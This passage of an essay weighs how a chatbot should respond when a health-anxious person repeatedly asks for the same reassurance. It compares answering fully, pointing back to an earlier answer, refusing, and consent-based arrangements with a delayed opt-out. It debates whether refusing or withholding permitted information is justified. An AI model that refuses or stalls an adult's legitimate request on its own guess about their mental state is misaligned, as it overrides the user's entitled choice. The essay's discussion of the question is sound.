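The disagreement about paternalism is harder to resolve. Someone could reasonably argue that a chatbot should answer the sixth question as fully as the first. Adults are entitled to information about their own health, and they shouldn't have to explain to a chatbot why they want it again. The model may also be wrong about why they are asking. The evidence that reassurance makes anxiety worse is weak, while people consistently describe refusal as distressing. Some also say that reassurance from AI helps them. On this view, the developer would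 be causing definite distress now to prevent a harm that no one has demonstrated.

This is a good argument against withholding the answer, but a weaker one against mentioning the repetition. The first answer is still on the screen, and the chatbot can point to it or offer to explain any part that wasn't clear. Someone who has forgotten the warning signs loses a few seconds, while someone stuck in a loop gets something other than the same reassurance for a sixth time. Referring back is easier to defend than declining to answer because a wrong guess about the person does very little harm.

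Answering every time is also a choice. Anthropic calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, but it also calls enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive. A developer that always gives people what they ask for when they are most frightened is putting that wish ahead of the one they might express the next day.

After the second or third repetition, a chatbot could ask the person what they want, for example, "Would you like me to point it out if we come back to this question?" That leaves the choice with the user and doesn't label them as ill. But someone who says yes may plead for an answer two hours later. If the chatbot gives in at once, the agreement has little effect, and if it refuses, it overrules an adult who has changed their mind. One compromise would be to let the person cancel the agreement at any time, with the change taking effect the next morning, while still answering questions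 about new symptoms immediately.
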